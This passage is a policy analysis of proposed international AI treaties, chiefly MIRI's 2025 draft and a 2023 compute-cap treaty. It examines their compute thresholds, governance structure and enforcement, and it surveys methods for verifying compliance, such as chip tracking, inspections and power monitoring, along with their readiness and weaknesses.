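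Villalobos and Maas favour a framework convention open to all states partly because they fear two rival treaties, one led by the United States and its allies and the other by China. A broad convention could cover both safety and benefit-sharing. It would also let governments postpone detailed rules while they learn more about the technology. A single detailed treaty might keep poor rules in place for decades, because treaties with many members are hard to amend.

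Villalobos and Maas also see serious drawbacks in this approach. Governments may do only the minimum that a vague duty requires. The need for a framework is a sign of political stalemate, so the protocols are likely to be slow too. AI may also do harm sooner than climate change, or harm that is harder to repair. Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend a hybrid that includes specific duties and verification from the start on matters where states already agree. The convention would list the protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and could make access to markets or to AI's benefits depend on compliance.

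This hybrid is a better design than a bare framework, but it requires some of the agreement that a framework is meant to avoid needing. Villalobos and Maas suggest that states might already accept bans on some highly advanced systems, including those capable of longer-range planning. But the UN resolutions they cite show agreement only that AI should be safe and trustworthy, and companies already sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks. Their example of a hybrid, the 1989 Basel Convention on hazardous waste, is also only partly encouraging. It set detailed rules on moving waste but left liability for damage to a protocol. States adopted that protocol in 1999, but a quarter of a century later too few had ratified it to bring it into force.

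### The danger of an empty shell

Critics worry that framework conventions reduce the pressure to act. After a disaster, leaders could sign a new convention and promise to set limits later, but the public would have lost interest by the time negotiators reached the difficult questions. Villalobos and Maas also warn that a weak convention could create an illusion of comprehensive regulation and crowd out better solutions. But they suggest that almost any agreement may be better than none, because members can fill the gaps over time.

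The historical cases cannot settle this disagreement because nobody knows what governments would have done without the climate convention, but they do suggest that timing matters. The Vienna Convention did little to relieve pressure for stronger action because governments concluded it before the ozone hole became news, when the alternative was probably no treaty at all. A vague AI convention signed today would likewise do little to reduce the chance of a stronger agreement. But if governments spent the months after a disaster negotiating a vague convention, they could use up their best chance to agree on actual limits.

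The same draft could therefore be useful before a crisis and harmful after one. If governments have not concluded a framework convention on AI when a disaster comes, its supporters should be ready to offer a short treaty with specific duties instead.

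## What the existing draft AI agreements contain and how ready they are

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025 contains many specific duties that governments could adopt after an AI disaster. It runs to more than fifty pages with commentary and appendices. Its fifteen articles are meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence until people know how to do so safely, which could take decades. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

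An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, accompanied a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Both versions set the same main limits but put different governments in charge.

### Two governments in charge

Article I forbids parties to develop superintelligence and requires them to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop it elsewhere. It would be hard to prove that a company was trying to build superintelligence, so under Article II, AI development that breaks the limits without authorisation is presumed to be an attempt. Inspectors would only have to show that a training run was too large.

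The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could admit other members later. Its members would decide by consensus and fund the whole system. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would track chips, review training runs and update the definitions. In an emergency, the body's director-general could immediately change the compute thresholds, the limit on chip clusters or the list of restricted research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

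The earlier version, in If Anyone Builds It, had a much more conventional structure. It proposed an International Superintelligence Agency with an annual conference of all parties and a fifteen-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, the conference would elect the other ten members, and most decisions would need only a majority. Scher and colleagues explain the change by arguing that a small council can revise the rules faster, and that the United States and China would have outsized influence in any case. The new arrangement is probably easier for those two governments to accept, but harder for the rest.

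The draft also gives China and the United States each a veto over enforcement against itself. Any party may request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, but the council must approve it by consensus. China could therefore block an inspection of a Chinese military base, and the United States could block one in Nevada. The clause is adapted from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it.

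To compensate, the draft gives the American and Chinese governments a large role in checking each other. Each would run its own verification effort using its intelligence services, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with them. Inspectors from both countries would have to be present and give written approval before any training run above the monitoring threshold could start. An Indian company planning a medium-sized run in Bangalore, for example, would need both signatures. The draft is very strict about runs that developers declare, but rather weak on secret sites in the United States and China, which are the countries best able to hide them.

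### Limits on training and chips

The draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for training above 10²² FLOP. It also limits post-training, which is further training of an existing model, to 10²³ FLOP. This limit is aimed at older models. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many of these are free to download, so they could not be recalled under a treaty. Under the draft, people could keep using them but not modify them heavily.

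A developer seeking approval for a training run would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation. It could use only techniques on an approved list and would hand over copies of the model on request. The technical body could pause the run if the model began to show worrying abilities. It could also make exceptions for uses such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety testing, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

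Articles V to VII cover chips. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be housed in a declared facility, although its owner could keep it and continue using it for permitted work. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site or a fast connection, or are used together on the same task. Three eight-chip servers in one building would be covered, apparently even if they belonged to three unrelated university labs.

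Chip factories that nobody could monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and owners would have to switch off any cluster if inspectors could not tell what it was doing. Parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement. Access to chips is the main reward for joining, and it gives smaller countries a practical reason to sign even if they doubt the danger.

### A worked example

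The limit on training and the limit on clusters depend on each other. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a well-run training job might use 40% of that capacity. The time a run takes, in seconds, is then

t = C / (n × 10¹⁵ × 0.4),

where C is the total number of operations and n is the number of chips. Sixteen chips would perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ useful operations per second and reach 10²² FLOP in about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days. The table applies the same formula to larger clusters. Its last column gives the date by which Scher and colleagues expect authorities to have registered clusters of each size, counting from the start of the agreement.

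| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10²² FLOP (approval needed) | Time to 10²³ FLOP (post-training ban) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (full ban) | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years | Year 2 |
| 100 | 3 days | 29 days | 9½ months | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | Day 1 |

Scher and colleagues make less cautious assumptions. They suppose the cheater uses half of each chip's capacity and 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but roughly twice as fast. Sixteen chips would then reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. On those figures, authorities would register clusters of each size at about the time those clusters could finish a banned run, which is presumably how the dates were chosen. But Article V gives countries only 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit. A government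 could therefore be in breach from day 121 for not registering small clusters that the appendix doesn't expect it to find until the second year.

The 16-chip limit works less well against secret post-training than against training from scratch. Somebody could download a powerful older model and exceed the post-training limit in six months on a legal cluster that no inspector visits. On the faster assumptions it would take about ten weeks. The training would be illegal, but probably only a whistleblower would reveal it.

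Hidden clusters of moderate size are the other weak point. About 80 H100s, which would cost around $2.5 million at 2025 prices, could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. Scher and colleagues think investigators could find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect that finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be "quite difficult". They also estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

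An evader might instead split a training run among many small clusters in different places. The draft would count these as one cluster, because its definition includes chips that work together even over a slow connection, but inspectors would first have to discover the connection. The draft also restricts research into methods that would make this kind of training practical.

The limits may still be useful despite these problems. Scher and colleagues set the ban slightly below the scale of near-leading models in August 2025, a level they did not expect to be dangerous. One secret run just above it would break the agreement but pose little threat. But that margin shrinks as researchers find ways to train better models with less computation, so the draft also has to restrict that research.

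### Restrictions on research

Article VIII would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many sites, making AI chips, and designing faster or more efficient chips. The technical body would class each kind of research as either banned or controlled, and researchers could continue controlled work under monitoring. Parties could not fund, publish or teach banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

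Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Governments could also track where people with the relevant skills work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies have perhaps only 5,000 technical staff. Tracking the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences would be much harder.

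The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues is very broad for a treaty. Under it, Nvidia might need permission to design its next AI chip, and a professor could break the law by lecturing on a new training method. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and defend it only as necessary to prevent superintelligence.

The closest precedent for the drafts' bans on AI research is American nuclear law, under which some information about atomic weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. The courts have never settled whether this rule is constitutional. Their best chance came in 1979, when the government sued to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case. An AI research ban would probably bring the question back to court. If the ban were struck down, the United States could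 not enforce it at home, and a treaty that its most important member could not enforce would be weak from the start.

### Force and withdrawal

Article XII of the draft would allow a state to take "Protective Actions" if it had credible evidence that somebody was building superintelligence or was about to. These include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. The target country need not have joined the agreement. The state should normally try sanctions and other peaceful measures first, and it would have to explain its action publicly. It could not use the threat as an excuse to annex territory or change a government. Other parties would promise not to retaliate.

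Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements usually leave such threats unstated. They prefer to spell them out because they see deterrence as central and a written clause can also set limits. The legal basis is weak. A country that had not joined could treat a strike as an act of war. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but lawyers have long disagreed about whether that right allows a state to strike first, and an attack on a data centre would be unusually hard to justify.

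The clause also fits badly with the council's voting rule. If American intelligence found a secret Chinese project, China could block the inspection and any formal finding against it. The United States could then impose sanctions alone or attack China, a nuclear power. If it attacked, it could block any council finding that it had gone too far. Governments would probably remove this article first. They might lose little by doing so, since the draft's commentary concedes that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

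A state must give twelve months' notice to withdraw. During that time it would have to remove or disable its chip clusters and chip-making equipment under supervision, and it could still face Protective Actions afterwards. Scher and colleagues have in mind North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. But the rule would apply to the United States too, and it is hard to imagine the Senate approving a treaty that the country could leave only by dismantling its AI industry.

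Smaller countries have another reason to hesitate. The council's members could amend the agreement for everyone by consensus, while other parties could only make suggestions. A country that objected to an amendment could leave, but it would have to give up its chips.

### What its authors doubt

Scher and colleagues do not present the text as ready to sign. They describe the numbers as guesses that need further study, leave many details to annexes, and expect governments to divide the subject among several agreements. They cite historical precedents for each article as evidence that states can accept such measures, but not that the measures would work for AI. If Anyone Builds It is blunter about the drafters' qualifications: "We are not policymakers and we are not well-versed in international law."

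They also openly acknowledge the agreement's drawbacks. It would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead in AI, put sensitive information at risk during inspections, and create surveillance powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they believe the present course is likely to end in human extinction. A reader who puts that risk at one in a thousand could accept every factual claim in the commentary and still reject the agreement.

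In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence by doing research themselves, so inspectors could concentrate on stopping new training. That assumption has weakened because models now do a growing share of AI research. Inspectors would therefore also need to check what existing models were working on, which the commentary describes as much harder.

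### The 2023 compute cap treaty

Miotti and Wasil's earlier text, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, is a few pages long and has the same main limit. It draws on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and another 2023 proposal, a "blueprint" for a Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation. Scholefield and colleagues cite both 2023 proposals in the review that led to their own conditional treaty.

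| Subject | Scher and colleagues, 2025 | *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | The United States and China first, then as many states as possible | Any state |
| Limit | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, approval above 10²², and a ban on post-training above 10²³ | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP and national regulation above 10²¹ |
| Verification | Declared facilities, resident inspectors, challenge inspections and national intelligence | States report their own hardware and negotiate later about outside investigators |
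| Institution | Executive Council and technical body | Yearly conference in Geneva, with an agency to follow after more talks |
| Enforcement | Sanctions, loss of chips, and cyber or military action as a last resort | National law, emergency shutdown plans and reports to the UN Security Council |
| Amendment | Consensus of the Executive Council | Yearly review of the thresholds, with no voting rule |
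| Entry into force | No provision | 60 days after the second ratification |
| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice and removal of chips | 6 months' notice |

The shorter text would be quicker to negotiate, but some of its clauses would have surprising effects. It bans possessing and using models above the limit, as well as developing them. When Miotti and Wasil wrote it, the ban covered only a few systems. Today it would outlaw most of the leading chatbots and coding assistants, which people now depend on, and governments would have to find and delete every downloaded copy of the larger open models. The later draft lets people keep using existing models, which makes it much more plausible as an emergency measure.

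The 2023 treaty also defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, but developers now mostly train with 16-bit or smaller numbers. A company's lawyers could argue that a training run using these numbers barely counts towards the limit. Scher and colleagues close this loophole by counting the higher of the total operations and their 16-bit equivalent. An experienced treaty lawyer would probably have caught this problem and the mistaken reference to a "FLIP threshold" in Article XI.

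Neither draft has a suitable rule for entry into force. Under the 2023 text, Iceland and Malta could bring the treaty into effect between themselves even if American and Chinese companies kept training AI models. The 2025 draft sets deadlines that run from the day the agreement takes effect, but it has no article on how it takes effect. It leaves open whether signature would be enough or the US Senate would have to vote first. This is a serious omission from a text meant for emergencies. The notification convention adopted after Chernobyl took effect within weeks, largely because its rule for entry into force was easy to meet.

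### How ready are they?

Wilkinson and colleagues say an off-the-shelf agreement must have a fixed core and modular parts, and that officials must be able to enforce it through existing mechanisms. A draft's readiness also depends on whether any government has reviewed the text, whether its annexes exist, and whether there is a less ambitious version for a smaller crisis.

| Test | Scher and colleagues | *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* |
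|---|---|---|
| Fixed core | Mostly on paper, but no state has agreed to it | Partly, since the agency and investigations await later talks |
| Modular parts | Partly | Partly |
| Usable enforcement | Partly | Weak |
| Review by a government | None known | None known |
| Annexes | Planned but unwritten | None |
| Less ambitious version | An outline without treaty language | None |

Private drafters cannot meet the first requirement alone, because Wilkinson and colleagues want states themselves to agree on the main duties, the wording and the approach to compliance while the text is still a first draft. Scher and colleagues thank eight people by name for feedback, apparently none of them a serving official. The version of the Scher paper published in a 2026 conference volume leaves out the fifteen articles and refers readers to the online paper. Governments did negotiate the Council of Europe's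 convention, which GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) calls the first binding international treaty on AI, but it does not limit training compute.

The 2025 draft covers training, chips, research and inspections in separate articles, but these depend on one another. Without the register of chips, nobody could enforce the training limit, and without the research restrictions the limit would soon be too high. Scher and colleagues point out that states also used separate treaties to create the International Atomic Energy Agency, stop the spread of nuclear weapons and reduce their own arsenals, but those treaties depended on one another less. A negotiator could safely remove the draft's military clause or its rules on withdrawal, but few of the central articles.

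Enforcement would rely partly on existing tools. The United States controls exports of AI chips, and both the United States and China use sanctions and have intelligence agencies that can spot the largest data centres from the air. American officials would still need new laws to move privately owned chips, license training runs and punish forbidden research. Congress has passed that kind of law before, such as the 1998 act that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies, but only after the treaty was finished. Someone could draft an equivalent AI bill now. The 2023 draft treaty would send suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto a response.

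The missing annexes are probably the largest piece of unfinished work. In at least seven places, the 2025 draft has a bracketed note leaving something important for later, including the exact definition of an AI chip, the list of chip-making equipment, and how to monitor a training run. In 1943, the State Department's planners used brackets for finished alternatives from which Roosevelt and his allies could choose. The 2025 draft's notes offer no alternatives, which would leave negotiators without options to choose from if they turned to it a week after a disaster.

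### A treaty for a smaller crisis

The 2025 draft suits only one kind of crisis. Its preamble has governments declare their alarm at the prospect of superintelligence causing "the deaths of all people". Leaders might sign that after a frightening loss of control over an advanced model. They would be much less likely to sign it after AI agents shut down hospitals in several countries, though such an attack could create strong support for international rules.

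MIRI's *Summary*, an informal guide to the draft from May 2026, mentions a crisis or near miss as one event that could prompt rapid action, but it describes a gradual path to the full agreement. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and begin tracking their own chips. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange information about their most consequential systems, and notify each other before major training runs. They would negotiate limits and jointly test ways of checking them only after these steps.

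Those early steps are modest enough for a smaller crisis, but nobody has turned them into articles that governments could sign. Scher and colleagues call the sequence a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. *If Anyone Builds It* advised against taking smaller steps first, on the grounds that the situation was already out of hand. It did mention that MIRI researchers were working on proposals for governments that preferred smaller steps.

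Drafters could assemble a short agreement of this kind from the existing drafts without much difficulty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* already has articles on a hotline between leaders and on emergency plans, under which each state would regularly test its ability to stop a training run or cut off access to a dangerous model. The 2025 draft could supply protection for whistleblowers and a register of chips, perhaps limited at first to clusters of more than 10,000 chips, which are the easiest to find. Drafters would need to write a clause on advance notice of large training runs and another bringing the agreement into force once the United States and China had both signed. MIRI's researchers would consider such a treaty badly inadequate because it would not stop anyone from building superintelligence, but two governments that distrusted each other could plausibly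 accept it within weeks of a serious incident.

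## Verification plans and institutions that must exist before a draft can be used

Two frightened governments could sign a short agreement on AI training within weeks of an incident, but they could not check it properly for years, because they would first have to train inspectors, test measuring devices and construct secure buildings. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but it did not enter into force until 1990. By then, scientists from each country had measured an explosion at the other's test site, and negotiators had written new verification rules.

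Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compared several kinds of AI agreement. They judged that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions were deliberately pessimistic, including that developers can spread training across many small sites with little loss. A cruder agreement could start much sooner.

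### Finding the chips

A limit on training does little if one side has a warehouse of chips that the other doesn't know about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and a hidden building may be hard to detect. Each government would first declare its chips. Inspectors would then count them, check for tampering and install cameras to make sure none left the building. MIRI says this could begin almost immediately with current technology. Meanwhile, intelligence agencies would look for undeclared sites.

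It would be more convenient to check a chip's location remotely. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The chip's owner can delay the reply but cannot speed it up. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this as a new method that export authorities could introduce with existing technology.

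The weak point is the secret key each chip uses to sign its replies. Engineers who extracted the key could put it in another device near the server and move the chip anywhere. According to MIRI, current chips could not stop a well-resourced attacker from doing this, so the method would be useful for catching smugglers long before a rival government could trust it.

### Getting inspectors inside

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable" but warns that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Permanent inspectors would come closer to continuous monitoring, but keeping one post staffed day and night takes about five people, allowing for shifts, leave and training. Keeping two inspectors on duty at each of 50 sites would therefore require about 500 people, all of whom would need to know enough about data centres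 to notice a cable that should not be there. Governments could probably borrow the first few dozen from their own agencies and from industry within weeks, but the rest would take much longer to recruit.

The need to protect military secrets is another obstacle to verification, and governments can reduce it now without negotiating with anyone. Harack and colleagues suggest that governments avoid putting AI facilities next to sensitive equipment such as advanced weapons, so that future inspectors would not have to walk past it. This would cost little for sites that are still being planned.

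### Working out what the chips are doing

Most chips that run existing models can also train new ones, and an inspector looking at a rack of servers cannot tell which is happening. The main proposal is "compute accounting". The operator logs every job, and verifiers rerun some of them on hardware that both sides trust. The verifiers then add up the time the verified jobs would have taken and check whether the chips had enough time left for a banned training run.

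The margin for error is small. Take a data centre with 10,000 H100s, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second:

chip-hours available in 30 days = 10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million

chip-hours needed for 10²⁴ FLOP = 10²⁴ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 694,000

If verifiers confirmed 90% of the month's work, the remaining 720,000 chip-hours would be just enough to break the ban in the MIRI draft. The draft also requires approval for runs starting at 10²² FLOP, and verifiers would have to account for about 99.9% of the month's work to rule out a run of that size.

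Other researchers hope to recognise training from outside the computer. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a building's power as a fixed load plus the load from AI, and looks for this rhythm, which is absent from its model of ordinary use. In one illustration, the rhythm is 0.9 cycles per second for training and 0.5 for fine-tuning, a form of post-training. However, a building's electrical system can suppress a narrow band of frequencies, and if the rhythm falls within that band, the signal of training disappears while the rest of the pattern looks normal. A government trying to cheat would have reason to arrange this.

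Sensors closer to the chip may be harder to fool. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current that an Nvidia H200 draws, and a related data set includes training hidden inside a job declared as serving users. Hidden training is the right kind of test, but laboratory results may not carry over to a building with 100,000 chips and an uncooperative owner.

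*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes putting network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable, on every link between a data centre and the outside world. These taps would make it harder to get a secretly trained model out of the building, though they would not directly prevent the training. Taps on the links between chips could capture parts of the calculation.

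Researchers differ on how soon such devices could be ready. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and deploy them with as little as several months of focused work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect that states could get around them until research makes substantial progress. Both could be right, since a device that works in a cooperative data centre may fail against a government determined to defeat it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one tamper-resistant monitor in less than two years, and then fit it beside existing chips. For an agreement between rivals, their estimate is probably a better guide than several months.

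Scher and Thiergart also describe a simpler physical restriction. Operators could divide their chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group but very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text to and from users but not the volume of data that chips need to exchange during a large training run. This would require only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code. The restriction would work less well as researchers found ways to train models over slow connections.

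People can provide evidence sooner than devices can. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, count whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as three of six possible layers of verification. These three need relatively little preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A secret project at a large American company might leak within weeks, while one inside a military programme could stay hidden for years.

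### Judging the evidence without exposing secrets

Verifiers sometimes have to examine code or a model that its owner will not show them. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides would build and guard together. When a company ran a job, its equipment would produce a cryptographic commitment, a short string calculated from the job's data. The string would reveal nothing about the data, but even a small change to the data would produce a different string. The company would later load the data into the neutral centre, where software would check that it matched the string and followed the rules. Inspectors would see only the result of this check.

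Leading AI chips already have security features that could help with this. The neutral centre still needs basic design work, and Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Harack and colleagues think a complete system could be working within a few years. Until then, governments would have to choose between exposing secrets and accepting weaker evidence. This is a serious obstacle for China, which refuses to let outsiders examine its models' weights.

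Somebody also has to interpret the results. Governments rarely create a new international agency to do this for an agreement between two countries. Uppsala University (2026) reports from a data set of treaties that bilateral agreements rely on the parties to inspect each other 95% of the time. A first agreement between the United States and China would probably do the same, which would save the years it might take to set up an agency.

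Inspectors under an AI agreement should begin with questions they can answer by counting. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that a nuclear inspector can count centrifuges without being as capable as the people who built them, but judging what an AI can do requires expertise equal to the developer's. MIRI's March 2026 summary says that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, so extra inspectors would not help an agreement that depended on certifying models as safe.

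### What is ready and what is not

The table lists the main measures in order of readiness. The times given for the first four are rough, because researchers say only that such measures need little preparation.

| Measure | What it could show | State in 2025–26 | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and national intelligence | Where the largest sites are | Long used in arms control | Days or weeks |
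| Switching sites off | That nobody is training there | No new technology needed | Days |
| Inspectors, chip counts and cameras | That declared chips are still in place | Deployable, but needs access and staff | Weeks for the first sites |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Hidden projects | Simple, with uncertain results | Weeks |
| Limits on connections between chips | That small groups of chips cannot join a large run | Minor changes to existing equipment | Probably months |
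| Network taps and power sensors | Whether activity roughly matches declarations | Research and early pilots | Several months at best; longer against a hostile state |
| Tamper-resistant monitors beside chips | What each chip is running | Designs | Up to two years, then fitting |
| Neutral data centre | Whether secret code and models follow the rules | Early research | A few years |
| New features inside chips | Detailed records of use | Unsolved technical problems | Several years |

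New chip features take longest because designers have to develop them, companies such as Nvidia and Huawei may have to cooperate, and the new chips then have to replace a large share of those in use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which calls for a global "pause button" for AI training, also acknowledges that measures that require hardware changes are not ready to deploy.

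### What a first-month agreement could promise

In its first month, an agreement would have to rely on the measures at the top of this table. The United States and China could declare every site with more than 10,000 AI chips, admit each other's inspectors to count them, and halt large training runs for 90 days. The easiest way to prove the halt would be to switch off the sites used mainly for training. An idle data centre draws little electricity and gives off little heat, so inspectors could recognise one in person or from satellite images, but a busy one could be running almost any computation. Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access can often substitute for missing technology, and this is an extreme case.

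Many large sites also serve customers, and few governments would cut off the hospitals and businesses that depend on them. Those sites could keep running with inspectors present, but for the first few months each side would have to trust the other's account of much of what happened inside. The agreement could not rule out training on a few hundred hidden chips, but it could credibly offer a temporary halt at the largest known sites, which would matter most if the danger came from the newest and largest models.

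Drafters could turn this crude beginning into an incentive. The agreement might let a site restart once inspectors had limited the connections between its chips, and later give its owner more freedom in return for accepting better monitoring devices. Companies losing money on idle sites would then want the devices to work. But these clauses would not help if engineers started designing the devices only after governments had signed.

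### A crisis role for AI safety institutes

AI safety institutes have some of the expertise needed in an emergency. Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House note that the institutes already collaborate on benchmarks and joint model tests, and that their agreements with leading companies give them access other public bodies lack. The crisis duties the researchers propose for the institutes would also require stable funding and staff close to political decision-makers. The researchers want the institutes' international network to host rapid-response teams that would diagnose an incident and help contain it, as cybersecurity teams do.

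Wilkinson and colleagues would start with teams from allied countries, which already trust each other with intelligence. These teams could form quickly, but the Chinese government would have little reason to believe them if they traced an incident to a Chinese model. Testing models is also a different job from auditing data centers, so governments should not assume that a well-run testing institute could quickly become an inspectorate. It could more plausibly advise the inspectors and explain the evidence to ministers.

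### Contact between governments

Washington and Beijing made some progress on communication in September 2026, when they agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to open a channel for incidents, which China's State Council confirmed the next day (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House did not say what would count as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). American officials had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security.

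Without a definition, officials may hesitate to use the channel when they are unsure how serious a problem is, as Soviet officials were after Chernobyl. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, offers a fuller design. Technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists would meet in subgroups and review incidents afterwards, while existing defence channels would handle military cases. Regular meetings would also let officials on each side learn whom to call.

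Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. The administration may still find the channel easier to accept than an inspectorate, because the channel does not commit either country to inspections.

### Tests and rehearsals

Engineers have begun to test some of the equipment. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes two projects under way in 2026. Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of H200s that uses network taps and reruns declared work to check it. Lucid Computing, a startup, operates servers with H100 chips. A government-funded "red team" tries to defeat the checks on these servers, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. The second project is more informative, because a method that only its inventors have attacked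 is not much use against a state. Both accounts come from the companies involved, and racks of servers are tiny compared with the sites that a treaty would cover.

Demand for this work is growing. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported in July that employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discussed how the two countries could develop verification methods that both would trust.

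Political rehearsals matter too. Chatham House has run scenario exercises that push participants to consider how their decisions would affect later rules, and Wilkinson and colleagues recommend more of them. In such an exercise, officials could quickly discover that nobody knows who is allowed to order a data centre to shut down.

A joint technical exercise would be more ambitious. Amodo cites as a model the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, which involved American and Soviet measurements at nuclear test sites. For AI, the two governments could borrow a small data centre in a third country such as Singapore and fill it with older chips. One team would hide a training run among ordinary jobs, and the other would try to find it. The inspectors would learn which of their methods failed, and neither government would have to reveal a secret or accept any limit on its own companies.

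### Building powers before agreeing on limits

A government that had no intention of limiting itself could also use much of this machinery. A register of chips shows which companies could build a rival model, and some devices that detect a forbidden job could also block it. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose hardware that could shut down large clusters remotely. If officials built such a system for a treaty that never came, they might use it against competitors or critics. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could also expose sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate power.

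The danger depends on whether governments only develop the tools or also install them. Training inspectors, attacking prototypes in a laboratory and designing a neutral data centre give officials little new control over computers. Governments could do all this now and keep the equipment in storage. New features inside chips are harder to justify, because manufacturers would have to include them years before anyone had agreed to a limit, so having that option ready for a crisis means accepting some of the risk in advance.

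Safeguards would reduce the risk but not remove it. Baker and colleagues would monitor only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, which would exclude almost all ordinary computing. They would also require several parties to approve any enforcement through the monitoring system. Wilkinson and colleagues want courts and public scrutiny to restrain emergency powers. Legislators could also allow devices that only record activity and forbid ones that can switch a chip off, at least until a treaty exists. This would slow an emergency shutdown somewhat, but inspectors could still disconnect the chips by hand.

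Export controls are the most likely way for some of these tools to come into use early. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* presents export controls as a chance to test methods that later AI agreements could use, while also strengthening American controls. Testing them this way would provide practical experience much sooner than waiting for a treaty. But the United States would be checking other countries' chips without submitting to the same checks, and China might then be less willing to accept the technology in an agreement between equals.

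## How draft AI agreements go out of date

Engineers may need years to build the tools for checking compliance with an AI agreement, and the draft text will go out of date in the meantime. Algorithms improve, so a fixed compute limit permits more capable models each year. The facts behind the draft also change as companies train more models and sell more chips. Political changes can leave the text relying on institutions or alliances that no longer exist.

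### How fast a compute limit loosens

Scher and colleagues set their ban at 10²⁴ FLOP partly to leave a margin for better algorithms. They assume that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If it falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a limit of L permits models as capable as those that a limit of

L × gᵗ

would have permitted at the start. With L = 10²⁴ and g = 3, the limit after two years allows what 9 × 10²⁴ would have allowed at first. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which came out in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit. On the same assumption, a developer could match it today with about a third of the limit.

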